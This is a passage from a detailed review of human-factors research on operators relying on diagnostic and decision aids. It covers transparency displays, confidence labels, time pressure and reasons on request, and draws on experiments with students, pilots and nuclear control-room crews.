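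Andersson describes both an out-of-the-loop problem and a loss of skill among these operators. When the automation does more, operators can know less about what the control system is doing. Their skills fade because they get too little practice, both in training and in live operation. This matches Bainbridge's prediction about lost practice. A simulator experiment lasting a few days would miss such a slow change.

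Andersson distinguishes problems caused by the degree of automation from usability problems, and traces the turbine operators' difficulties to several levels of the organisation as well as to the control room. The evidence comes mostly from interviews, and the system acts on the turbine rather than giving advice. This is good reason to believe that licensed operators can fall out of the loop, but it can't show how often they make worse decisions as a result.

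### An experiment that could decide the matter

A better test would give licensed crews a diagnostic aid in a full-scope simulator and vary only how much the aid does. One version would gather the relevant readings on one screen, another would add a diagnosis such as "coolant leak, loop 2", and a third would also recommend isolating the loop. Each crew would use one version over several sessions of routine faults, in which the aid was correct and the crew had other work to do. The experimenters would record how quickly and accurately the crews handled the faults.

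Then, without warning, a faulty flow sensor would make the aid attribute a leak in loop 3 to loop 2. This would be the kind of systemic failure Skraaning and Jamieson want researchers to study, and it would produce the wrong advice that Wickens and colleagues found missing. The crews using the first version would see the same faulty reading without a diagnosis. Each crew would face the failure only once, because a repeat would not surprise it. Someone playing the plant manager could telephone to ask for the sump level or the state of a valve, which would test the crew's awareness of current values without stopping the simulation.

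If the lumberjack effect holds, crews with the third version should do best in the routine sessions and worst when the sensor fails. A finding that they did no worse would favour Jamieson and Skraaning only if it were precise enough to rule out a loss large enough to matter, and both sides would have to agree on that size beforehand. A group of novices trained on the same simulator would help show whether any difference from the earlier studies came from expertise or from the realism of the task.

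This experiment would be hard to run because it needs many crews. If 20 per cent of crews with the weakest aid and 50 per cent of crews with the strongest shut off the wrong loop, the experimenters would need about 39 crews with each aid to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even that large a difference. At three operators per crew, comparing just those two versions would take 234 people. Several plants would probably have to pool their crews, perhaps during the simulator training that operators already attend.

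Halden has chosen a cheaper approach for now. Skraaning describes a compact simulator of a small modular reactor, a new type of nuclear plant, in which operators work one at a time and face systemic failures. In one type of scenario, the automation works toward its own goals and masks a fault in the plant. Testing operators individually makes larger samples easier to obtain, but it leaves out colleagues who might notice a mistake. Designers of these reactors often expect more automation and fewer operators, and there are no reliable data on them yet, according to *A human reliability analysis (HRA) taxonomy for small modular reactors (SMR)* (2026) from SSM, the Swedish nuclear regulator.

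## Whether showing the aid's reasons improves decisions

If operators misjudge advice because they cannot see how the aid reached it, showing them its reasons should improve their decisions. The fairest test uses a simple aid whose reasons the experimenters fully know and can display accurately, so that a poor result cannot come from a misleading explanation.

Whether showing the aid's reasons improves decisions can depend on how the experimenters score those decisions. Suppose an aid diagnoses 100 faults, 80 of them correctly, and a crew judges its diagnoses with and without seeing its reasons.

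| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted | 68 of 80 (85%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong diagnoses rejected | 10 of 20 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Good decisions in total | 78 | 82 |

Showing the reasons raised the crew's total accuracy, but the crew now catches six of the aid's errors instead of ten, and catching errors is much of the reason to have a crew check the aid. Showing the reasons is worthwhile only if following a wrong diagnosis does less than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one.

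Most of the gain in this example comes from agreeing more often, since the crew accepts 78 diagnoses without the reasons and 90 with them. Signal detection theory can separate a crew's readiness to agree from its ability to tell right advice from wrong. If "the advice is right" is the signal, sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The crew's d′ rises only from about 1.04 to 1.12. If it had not risen at all, and the crew had simply become ready enough to agree that it followed the same 14 wrong diagnoses, the crew would still have made about 81 good decisions.

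### Choosing a vehicle for a mission

Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has run several experiments with an aid of this simple kind. Participants decide which of two uninhabited vehicles, such as a drone and a boat, to send to a search area. They compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and visibility to others, and the importance of each factor varies by mission. Storms, traffic and other conditions along a route change these figures. Software called the Recommender makes the same comparison and recommends a vehicle, but it sometimes leaves out a condition or miscalculates its effect.

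The more transparent display shows this calculation in bar charts. If the Recommender has left out a storm, the storm appears on the map but not in the charts, so participants can find the exact mistake by comparing the two. Most real aids could not let users do this.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students each complete 100 missions with these charts and another 100 with a sparser display, which showed only how much weight the Recommender gave to travel time, fuel and visibility. The Recommender was right on 75 per cent of missions. About half of the students also saw its confidence in each recommendation.

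| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Good decisions overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 85% | 72% | 82% |
| Full calculation | 91% | 73% | 87% |
| Sparse, with confidence | 87% | 72% | 83% |
| Full calculation, with confidence | 91% | 73% | 87% |

Students chose more accurately, decided faster and trusted the Recommender more when they saw the full calculation. In unaided practice missions they had chosen correctly about 83 per cent of the time, so the aid may not have improved their accuracy when it had the sparse display. With the full calculation, they did better than they had alone and better than the Recommender. The comparison with their unaided performance is rough, because the practice missions came first and there were only 20 of them.

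But almost all of the improvement came from accepting correct advice. Even when they could see the calculation, students followed more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations.

Among students who did not see the Recommender's confidence, the charts did improve their ability to tell right advice from wrong, with d′ rising from 1.79 to 2.18. But these students also became readier to agree, which cancelled the benefit when the advice was wrong. A rough calculation from the group averages suggests that with the same rise in d′ but no greater readiness to agree, they would have rejected about five percentage points more of the wrong advice.

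This bias towards agreeing, as Tatasciore and colleagues call it, was not necessarily a mistake. When an aid is right three times in four and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the best strategy is to lean towards agreeing by log(3)/d′, or about 0.61 standard deviations with the sparse display and 0.50 with the full one. The students leaned by only 0.23 with the sparse display and 0.40 with the full one, so the fuller display brought them closer to the best strategy. In a plant, the two errors would not be equally harmful. If following wrong advice did three times the harm of rejecting right advice, the best strategy with this aid would be to lean neither way, and the extra readiness to agree would do harm.

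The same pattern had appeared in two earlier experiments from Loft's group. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report a worse result from another experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, in which participants with more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and became poorer at telling it from right advice. This is an exception to Wickens's tally of 15 studies, in which transparency never made failures worse.

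Letting people choose how much they see does not seem to help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that participants were no more accurate when they could choose the level of transparency than when it was fixed.

### Aids that are often or seldom wrong

People have more reason to check an aid that often makes mistakes. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested whether transparency helps equally with good and poor aids. They assigned 193 people to a Recommender that was reliable on either 65 or 90 per cent of missions. Half of each group saw only its final scores for each vehicle, and the other half also saw how it had calculated them.

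When people saw only the final scores, they used correct advice less well if it came from the less reliable Recommender than if it came from the more reliable one. When they saw the full calculation, this difference disappeared. They still trusted the less reliable version less, but could apparently tell when its advice was sound. This is good evidence that showing reasons can reduce disuse, though the scoring complicates it. People were scored as using correct advice well only if they chose the recommended vehicle and also correctly judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The full calculation made that judgement easier, so some of the improvement may have been in checking the information rather than in choosing the vehicle.

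Transparency did not reduce misuse of the more reliable Recommender. People rejected 65 per cent of its wrong advice when they saw the full calculation and 67 per cent when they saw only the scores. With the full calculation, they rejected 76 per cent of the wrong advice from the less reliable version. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people examined the calculation less closely when the Recommender was usually right, but they did not track eye movements, so they could not tell whether people had skipped the calculation or misunderstood it. Each person received at most 12 wrong recommendations from the more reliable version, so the estimates are imprecise.

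In these experiments, showing the aid's reasons helped most when people would otherwise have rejected correct advice, and did little for people who followed wrong advice. This weakens the view that hidden reasoning is the main cause of poor decisions, because the greatest danger to a crew with a good aid is the rare wrong diagnosis. Opacity may therefore explain disuse (rejecting correct advice) better than misuse (following wrong advice), although its critics have mostly worried about misuse.

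### Reasons without a recommendation

If delegation is the main cause, the recommendation itself discourages people from thinking, and the same information should help more when there is no recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this by giving 142 students the vehicle task. One group saw no calculations, one saw the final scores, and one saw how the software had reached them. Every student did 60 missions with a recommendation, which was right 82.5 per cent of the time, and 60 without one.

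Students chose the right vehicle on 89 per cent of missions with a recommendation and 85 per cent without. If anything, the calculations helped more when students also had a recommendation. In that case, students who saw calculations were right 91 per cent of the time, about four or five percentage points more often than those who saw none. Without a recommendation, the calculations made no reliable difference.

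Gegoff and colleagues had planned these separate comparisons in advance, but when they tested directly whether the benefit depended on a recommendation, they found no reliable interaction. The experiment is therefore evidence against the prediction that information helps more on its own, but it doesn't show that information helps only alongside a recommendation.

Recommendations may slightly reduce scrutiny. After each choice, students who saw calculations judged whether the information had been accurate. They were right 94 per cent of the time without a recommendation and 93 per cent with one. The difference was statistically reliable but too small to outweigh the benefit of the advice.

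Someone who blames delegation could fairly object that the software did most of the work in both conditions. It adjusted each vehicle's scores for the storms and traffic, and the conditions differed only in who made the final choice. A crew that is shown a calculated flow imbalance in loop 2 is in a similar position, even if the screen never displays the word "leak". Sixty missions are also too few to show any loss of skill.

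### Confidence figures and advance instruction

A confidence figure takes up less space than a full calculation, and it should direct people's attention to the advice most likely to be wrong. In the 2024 experiment, half of the students saw either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident" beside each recommendation. The Recommender's advice was right 90 per cent of the time when labelled "highly confident" and 60 per cent of the time when labelled "somewhat confident", and the students knew what each label meant.

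The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although the students did pay attention to them. When the Recommender was highly confident, they accepted 91 per cent of its right advice but rejected only 64 per cent of its wrong advice. When it was somewhat confident, they accepted 87 per cent of its right advice and rejected 74 per cent of its wrong advice. The gain from accepting more right advice at high confidence roughly cancelled the loss from accepting more wrong advice.

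Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt students to check the charts for the error, making the two kinds of transparency work better together, but they found no sign of this.

This null result shows only that confidence labels don't bring a large benefit in a task like this one, where a large benefit was hardly possible. By a rough calculation with a d′ of 2, a student who used the labels perfectly would have made only one or two more good decisions in every 100.

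A 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter did find a benefit among pilots using an aid for in-flight icing. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence as it changed followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the aid was right only 25 per cent of the time when its confidence was low. Some pilots rejected all its low-confidence advice, which worked well on average but meant they also rejected the advice that was right. A designer who knew that low-confidence advice was usually wrong might do better to withhold it.

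Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from displayed confidence. Students had to steer a simulated ship away from a collision while an aid called Caskade recommended turning left or right. In one experiment, 28 of the 32 recommendations were correct. In the other, with 56 students, 24 of the 32 were correct, and half the students also saw Caskade's confidence as a percentage.

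Students followed about 75 per cent of the recommended turns when shown the percentage and 72 per cent without it. They followed 61 per cent of the wrong recommendations with it and 51 per cent without it, though a difference of that size could easily be chance in groups this small. Showing the percentage had no detectable effect on how far apart the ships passed or on students' trust in the aid.

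The percentages were not very informative because they ranged only from 65 to 80, while Caskade's actual accuracy ranged from about 59 per cent on the hardest problems to 100 per cent on the easiest. A student who saw "78%" could not tell that such advice was never wrong. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this particular confidence figure than against confidence figures in general.

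The other test of Caskade was about what people know before they start. Rules of navigation favour turning right to pass behind the other ship, but a left turn is sometimes safer. In an earlier experiment, Caskade did not account for the rule, and students often rejected its recommendations to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues changed the software to take the rule into account and told 72 students that it did so. These students followed 61 per cent of correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48 per cent in the earlier experiment. They also followed fewer of the incorrect recommendations, 68 per cent compared with 85 per cent.

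A good explanation should produce this pattern, but the experiment can't establish that the explanation caused it, because the comparison group came from a previous study and the software had changed along with the instructions. Elsewhere in the paper, Pharmer and colleagues give the earlier figure for left turns as 63 per cent, perhaps for a different set of trials, and by that figure there was no improvement. They also report safer passing distances in the results but conclude in the general discussion that safety did not improve. At most, the findings suggest that people may accept surprising advice more readily if they know the aid already accounts for their objection.

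### A reason that told people little

Reading an aid's reasons may not improve people's decisions. In an experiment reported in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 people each moved a ship around a screen and watched six others to find the hostile one, which either hunted them by moving closer or shadowed them by copying their movements. The ships sometimes moved at random, so people had to gather evidence over many moves. After five moves, an aid began to highlight the ship it rated most suspicious, and was right about 87 per cent of the time.

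Half of the participants also saw a line of text giving the aid's reason, for instance that ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves. The aid raised accuracy from about 50 per cent to 75 per cent, but showing the reason had no detectable effect on accuracy. People who saw the reason followed 74 per cent of the aid's wrong choices, compared with 68 per cent for the others, a difference that could also be due to chance. Only trust clearly changed, averaging 5.49 on a seven-point scale with the reason and 5.03 without it.

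Participants do seem to have read the text. When it first appeared, they paused for about 2.3 seconds before their next move, up from 1.7 seconds on the move before. Patton and colleagues suggest that remembering earlier moves left them little capacity to use it. Alternatively, the text may only have described what they could already see. Once people had picked the correct ship, they identified its behaviour correctly about 93 per cent of the time, whether or not they had seen the reason.

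The text also described only the highlighted ship. Knowing that ship 2 had matched the pattern on 13 of 15 moves is much less useful without knowing whether ship 5 had matched it on 12. In the control-room example, "loop 2 flow does not balance" would have the same weakness if the flow in loop 3 did not balance either. The Recommender's charts compared both vehicles, which may partly explain why they helped more.

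After the experimenters removed the aid, people who had seen its reasons identified the hostile ship 50 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for those who had not. The first group may have learned something from the reasons, but each person had only two such trials and the difference was not reliable.

### Licensed crews and transparent automation

Skraaning and Jamieson's three experiments used licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The experiments tested transparency for automation that acts on the plant, not for a diagnostic aid, but they show how professionals use information about the automation in a realistic control room.

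Two of the experiments concerned devices that automate individual components, including controllers, protective systems, and interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold. On a conventional display, operators may see a valve move without seeing which device moved it. The transparent version showed what these devices were doing beside the components, with further detail on separate screens. In one experiment, it also included spoken messages.

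Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) summarise the results in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. With the transparent version, crews responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations in the process, completed more of their goals, and found the work less complex. They rated their own situation awareness higher only in the experiment with spoken messages, and only when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. Self-ratings are a poor guide to awareness, so the gains in detection and response time are stronger evidence.

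In the third experiment, an automatic agent carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold, while the crew monitored it and intervened if it stopped. The transparent version added two displays showing the agent's current step, alerts, and past and planned actions. With these displays, crews achieved no more of their goals, and their awareness and workload did not change. They detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked the plant's systems less often.

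Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews could not watch both the plant and the agent, and that the extra displays drew their attention from the plant. This seems likely, but the experiments do not isolate the cause. The agent did far more than the component automation, the crew's role was different, and the new information was on dedicated screens instead of beside the equipment. Agents might be harder to make transparent, or these displays might have been in the wrong place.

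This suggests that the leak software should mark the relevant flow and sump readings on the plant display instead of adding a screen of explanations, because a supervisor who looks at the marked readings also sees the state of the plant. The evidence is indirect, though, since nobody in these experiments had to accept or reject a diagnosis.

### Why reviews reach different conclusions

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments published between 2000 and the start of 2021 that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. They found 1,714 records and kept 17 studies, more than half of them on military tasks. The results depended on what the participants had to do.

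| Participants' task | Studies | Main pattern with more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the automation's proposals | 6 | Better acceptance and rejection of proposals in most studies that measured them, without more workload |
| Supervise the automation and intervene | 5 | Mostly better performance |
| Only watch the automation | 6 | Unclear, and little data on performance |

The studies of proposals are the closest to diagnostic advice, and their results are more encouraging than those from Loft's group. In some of the proposal studies, participants accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones when the aid was more transparent. Transparency can therefore reduce misuse, although it did not do so with the Recommender's charts.

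The review counts how many results pointed in each direction but does not calculate an average benefit, because too many studies reported incomplete statistics. Some samples were small, the smallest with ten participants, and 12 of the 17 studies used people who were not experts in the work.

Sargent, Walters and Wickens calculated average effects in a 2023 meta-analysis and found clear benefits, but Pharmer and colleagues describe its results inconsistently. They call the effect on accuracy large in their introduction but small to medium in their discussion, where they also describe a medium to large effect on compliance. If the second description is right, transparency changed how often people followed advice more than it changed how often they were right, which would fit the vehicle experiments.

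Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an earlier, more sceptical review that covered four models of transparency and five experiments. It found the evidence for the models incomplete or inconclusive. Even experiments that used the same model in similar settings had produced inconsistent results for awareness, workload and performance. Five experiments are too few to settle whether transparency has an effect, and some of the displays may have worked well.

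Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of outcome. An experiment in which people follow more of the aid's advice, both right and wrong, is a success if the reviewer measures compliance or acceptance of right advice, a modest success if the measure is total accuracy, and a failure if it is errors caught. Situation awareness and trust can change while all of these stay the same, as trust did in the hostile-ship experiment. A review that combines such outcomes as "performance" can hide the one that matters most to a plant.

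Reviewers also include different kinds of transparency and different tasks. Sargent and colleagues counted raw data, confidence ratings and instruction about the algorithm as transparency. Van de Merwe and colleagues left out experiments outside safety-critical work and those that measured only trust or usability, but they included six studies in which people just watched the automation. An average across monitoring tasks is little help in judging whether a crew should accept advice such as "coolant leak, loop 2".

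Experiments are hard to compare even when they share the most widely used model of transparency, the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model. Its levels cover what an aid is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Eight of the 17 studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review based their displays on it. Skraaning and colleagues found that researchers had built the levels differently from one study to the next, even within the laboratory that proposed the model. In some displays, information that belonged to one level appeared at another or at several. Skraaning and colleagues consider it premature to treat the model as validated, because a good or poor result might come from the model or from one team's version of it.

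The experiments in this section have the same problem. Loft's group treats the detailed calculation as the model's highest level, because it projects how a storm or traffic will affect each vehicle. But the calculation also shows how the Recommender reached its advice, which belongs a level lower in the model. Patton and colleagues use a different classification and reserve the highest level for the aid's confidence, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft treat as separate from transparency. Experiments from the same laboratory found that showing the detailed calculation helped in the vehicle task and that showing a confidence label made no overall difference, yet either result could be reported as the effect of "high transparency".

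## What time pressure changes

An aid's reasons can help operators only if they have time to look at them. A crew that reads "coolant leak, loop 2" while the pressure is falling may have about a minute to respond, and haste could make the aid's reasons either more or less useful.

Time pressure could make opaque advice more harmful. A crew that can't see why the aid chose loop 2 has to check the diagnosis against the raw readings, and a hurried crew is likely to skip that step. Hurried people may also anchor more strongly on the aid's answer. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, argue that they may stop adjusting away from it sooner, so wrong advice should mislead them more often. If so, showing the aid's reasons should help most when operators have the least time.

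Alternatively, time pressure could make transparency useless or even harmful, because reasons take time to read. Crews may skip the reasons and gain nothing from the display, or read them and act too late. The advantage of a transparent display should then shrink as the deadline tightens.

Time pressure may mostly impair the operator and leave the aid unaffected. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey suggest that an aid might cancel out the harm time pressure does to visual search. If so, hurried operators who rely more on a good aid could be making a sensible choice.

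### A budget of 60 seconds

Suppose the crew has 60 seconds before the leak damages the pumps. Shutting off a loop takes 20 seconds, which leaves 40 to decide. Working out the diagnosis from the raw readings would take 45 seconds, so with an opaque aid the crew can only accept the advice or ignore it. They would have time to check a display of the three readings that determined the diagnosis, which takes 15 seconds, but not to read a long written explanation, which takes 50.

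| Time before damage | Time left to decide | Diagnose afresh (45 s)? | Check three readings (15 s)? | Read long explanation (50 s)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 10 s | No | No | No |
| 60 s | 40 s | No | Yes | No |
| 90 s | 70 s | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With 60 seconds, a crew that reads the long explanation to the end will shut off the loop ten seconds too late. In general, if the crew has *T* seconds, acting takes *a*, checking the aid's reasons takes *c* and diagnosing afresh takes *d*, the reasons help the crew check the advice only when

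*c* < *d* and *c* ≤ *T* − *a*

Reading the long explanation takes longer than diagnosing the fault from scratch, so it doesn't help at any deadline. A crew with time to read it could instead make its own diagnosis, which wouldn't depend on the aid. The three readings help most when the crew has between 35 and 65 seconds. With less time, the crew can't check them, and with more, it could diagnose the fault itself, so displaying them saves only 30 seconds.

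Other alarms also take up the crew's time. If they take 30 of the 40 seconds the crew has to decide, the crew can't check the three readings either. Even a check that fits in the remaining time may miss an error caused by a faulty sensor.

### Whether hurried people follow more advice

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated uncrewed aircraft task with the help of a diagnostic aid. They varied the aid's reliability and the time available. People depended on the aid more when they were hurried. Their greater dependence improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure made performance worse when the aid was unreliable. According to *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, Rice and Keller had reported a similar rise in compliance in another 2009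 study.

This pattern suggests that hurried people accepted more advice, both right and wrong, although some of the loss with the unreliable aid could have come from their own judgement getting worse. Accepting more advice can help or harm, depending on how reliable the aid is. In an invented example, haste raises acceptance of right advice from 80 to 95 per cent, and of wrong advice from 50 to 80 per cent. With an aid that is right in 95 of 100 cases, the crew accepts about 14 more right diagnoses and one or two more wrong ones. With an aid that is right in only 60, it accepts nine more right diagnoses and 12 more wrong ones.

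Rice and colleagues see time pressure as a possible remedy for under-use of highly reliable aids. It would suit a control room poorly, because hurrying the crew would make them more likely to follow the aid's rare wrong diagnosis.

Hurried people seem to turn to an aid more often. Boussemart (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, found that people planning military strikes called on the software significantly more when time ran short near the end of a mission. The way they solved the problem did not change significantly. People can ask for help without accepting it, so this is only weak evidence about reliance on advice.

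Haste did not improve overall performance in either of two experiments on airport luggage screening. Manzey and a colleague, Tobias Rieger, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image, with no aid, a highly reliable aid or a less reliable one. In one experiment, the advice came before people inspected the bag, and haste reduced performance with or without an aid. In the other, the advice came after their own inspection, and haste reduced performance only for people who had no aid. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. The conflict with Rice and colleagues' result may be due to differences between the tasks, such as how hard the targets were to find.

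*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) measured how much of each bag people searched. The 45 novices uncovered each X-ray image piece by piece with a mouse, with either five or ten seconds per bag. For half of the bags, an aid displayed "no threat" or "threat item" without showing where the item was. It was right 85 per cent of the time, and nearly all of its errors were false alarms.

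People given five seconds were worse at detecting weapons, and they searched a smaller part of the bags that contained none. The aid made performance worse overall, which Rieger and colleagues attribute to its moderate reliability. It was also about as opaque as an aid can be. Checking a "no threat" result meant searching the whole bag, which was the entire task. Marking the suspicious area would make a "threat item" warning much quicker to check, but no similar shortcut can confirm that a bag is safe. A diagnostic aid that reports "no leak" has the same problem.

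Rieger and colleagues also told people that a missed deadline would count as an answer of "no threat". In a control room, running out of time also amounts to a decision, because the crew leaves every valve as it was.

The most direct evidence about wrong advice comes from Swaroop and colleagues, whose participants played doctors prescribing medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had its own symptoms and treatment rules. Software recommended a medicine and named an intermediate symptom that led to it. Some people saw this advice before deciding, some only after making an initial decision, some never, and some got a random mix of the three. Participants under time pressure also saw a timer meant to hurry them through each puzzle.

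In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without time pressure. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster than those in the other conditions but followed wrong recommendations more often. Swaroop and colleagues did not see this pattern among people without time pressure. The advice came with a reason that people could check, so a short explanation did not remove the problem. It may have reduced the problem, but the experiment could not test this because nobody received a recommendation without a reason.

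People may also keep working as if hurried after the time pressure ends. In a smaller experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, alternately with and without the timer. Introducing the timer changed the behavior of people who had not yet been hurried, but those who had been hurried behaved much the same after it was removed. People who followed many wrong recommendations in the first half of the session also tended to do so in the second, which suggests that a deadline might affect some members of a crew much more than others.

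Both this work and the luggage experiments support giving advice after the operator has formed a view. That is practical when forming a view takes a few seconds, but the crew in the example needs 45 seconds and has only 40. Advice held back until the crew had made a diagnosis would arrive too late. Giving advice after the operator has formed a view is also not always protective. Swaroop and colleagues describe research by Cao and co-workers in which time pressure raised or lowered reliance on such advice, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. They also note that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to good advice.

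There is therefore fairly good evidence that time pressure makes people accept more wrong advice, at least when the advice comes first. It plausibly makes them accept more correct advice too, but the evidence for this is mainly the improved performance with highly reliable aids in Rice and colleagues' experiment.

### Whether the reasons still help

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, varied both the display's transparency and the deadline to test whether transparency matters more or less under pressure. They used the vehicle task, in which people accept or reject software's advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, and gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to decide.

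The shorter time limit made people less accurate at accepting and rejecting advice, and they found the work more demanding. More transparency improved their accuracy, and they trusted the software more and found it more usable. But the added transparency did not offset the harm from the shorter limit. Tatasciore and Loft take this as a sign that time pressure can affect how people process the additional information.

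This counts against the prediction that reasons help most when time is shortest, because the tighter deadline should then have hurt people with the fuller display less. It only weakly supports the opposite prediction. Transparency helped overall, but much of that benefit could have come from the 25-second missions. Twelve seconds may have been enough to glance at the charts but not to compare them with the map, which is how people find an error in this task.

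Transparency does not necessarily slow people down. In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their group's experiments with this task and found that people made correct decisions faster with the fuller display. Reading the software's calculation seems to have been quicker than redoing it.

### Pilots with four tasks at once

An operator with too much to do can be short of time even without a deadline. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a US Army study, tested how transparency affects pilots in that position. The 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, had to monitor lights, answer radio calls, track a target and manage fuel all at once. Software estimated their workload from moment to moment so it could take over a task when they had too much to do and return it when they had too little.

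With voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest automating a task or taking it back, and the pilot decided whether to do so. With forced handover, the software made the change itself. The transparent display added a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act, whereas the opaque display had only the switches. Each pilot used each of the four combinations for ten minutes.

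Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload and reduced situation awareness, but their own averages don't fit that conclusion well. The table combines the two handover methods, and higher scores are better on every measure except workload.

| Measure | Opaque display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, as pilots rated it afterwards (0 to 100) | 61 | 61 |
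| Efficiency at doing several tasks at once | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for monitoring the lights | 65 | 67 |
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Prediction of what would come next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

The finding that transparency raised workload comes from a statistical test combining ten measures, including heart rate variability, pupil size and task scores. Pilots' own ratings did not differ. Only efficiency and the monitoring score differed reliably when considered individually, and both were better with the transparent display if the labels are correct. Understanding was better with the opaque display, as Vogl and colleagues say, but prediction was much better with the transparent one, contrary to what they say. Some of the labels may be wrong, and until this is resolved, the experiment is a poor reason to hide information from busy pilots.

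Voluntary handover had a clearer benefit. Pilots scored about 0.84 for understanding when they controlled the handover and 0.64 when the software did. However, one question asked which tasks the software had recently taken over, and that is easier to answer for a pilot who chose to hand them over. Pilots were also slightly worse at perceiving the basic facts with voluntary handover, scoring 0.56 compared with 0.64.

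The display made no reliable difference to trust, but voluntary handover improved it on a combined measure. Of the separate measures, only where pilots looked differed reliably; the trust questionnaires did not. With voluntary handover, pilots spent about half as much of their viewing time on the fuel task while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-founded trust, but complacent pilots would also have looked less.

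The overall tests also found an interaction between display and handover for workload and awareness, but not for trust. No single workload measure showed a reliable interaction, but prediction did. Average prediction scores were highest, at 0.72, for pilots with the transparent display and forced handover, which Vogl and colleagues rate as the worst combination. Pilots with the opaque display and voluntary handover, which they rate as the best, averaged 0.36.

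Even if the averages were consistent, they would bear only indirectly on diagnostic advice. The extra panel explained the software's reason for taking over a task, and a pilot could fly well without knowing it, but a crew deciding whether to shut off loop 2 needs the aid's reasons to judge whether the advice is right.

### Reasons on request

Vogl and colleagues recommend that pilots see such information only on demand or when they are less busy. That sounds like a good compromise for a control room too, since operators could ignore the aid's reasons until they needed them.

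Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments with the vehicle task, one with 73 students and the other with 88. The software was right on 80 per cent of missions. In some blocks of missions, students could choose whether to see its full calculation, which appeared immediately and did not clutter the screen. They asked for it on only 41 per cent of missions on average. In the second experiment, 21 students never asked for it and 12 asked every time.

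Students were no more accurate when they could request the reasons. This is weaker evidence against reasons on request than it seems, because in these two experiments students were not reliably better overall at telling right advice from wrong even on missions where the full calculation appeared automatically. Tatasciore and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people who requested information as they needed it were about as accurate as people who had to step through all of it, and decided faster. Reasons on request may therefore save time even when they don't prevent errors.

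In the first experiment, students rated each mission's difficulty before choosing a display. Missions for which they then requested the calculation had an average rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. Requesting the calculation more often for missions that seem harder is a reasonable way to save effort, but it would not protect a crew from a wrong diagnosis that looks obvious. If the leak software names loop 2 and the pressure there is falling, the crew may see no reason to ask for more.

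A mission's risk level made no clear difference to how often students asked for the calculation. They requested it on 40 per cent of high-risk missions, where choosing the wrong vehicle cost them more of their bonus, and on 37 per cent of low-risk ones.

Higher stakes did lead to more checking in an earlier experiment that also used money to represent risk. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) let people pay a small part of their earnings to check the software's advice with a calculator. When a decision was riskier, people used the calculator more and rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also found the work more demanding.

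The two results may differ because a calculator helps people settle whether the advice is right, whereas the full calculation gives them more material to work through. In a plant, operators might therefore be more likely to use a test that quickly confirms or rules out a leak in loop 2 than to read a page of reasons.

Loft and colleagues also gave some people a more transparent display. Their decisions were no more accurate, but they used the calculator less, and risky decisions no longer took them extra time. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it could be a large one for a crew with 60 seconds. The display may have given people information they would otherwise have calculated, so they needed fewer separate checks. Or seeing the reasons may have reassured them without helping them find errors. Because accuracy did not change, it is hard to tell from the experiment which explanation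 is right, and the difference would matter when the displayed reasons are wrong.

### An emergency in the operating theatre

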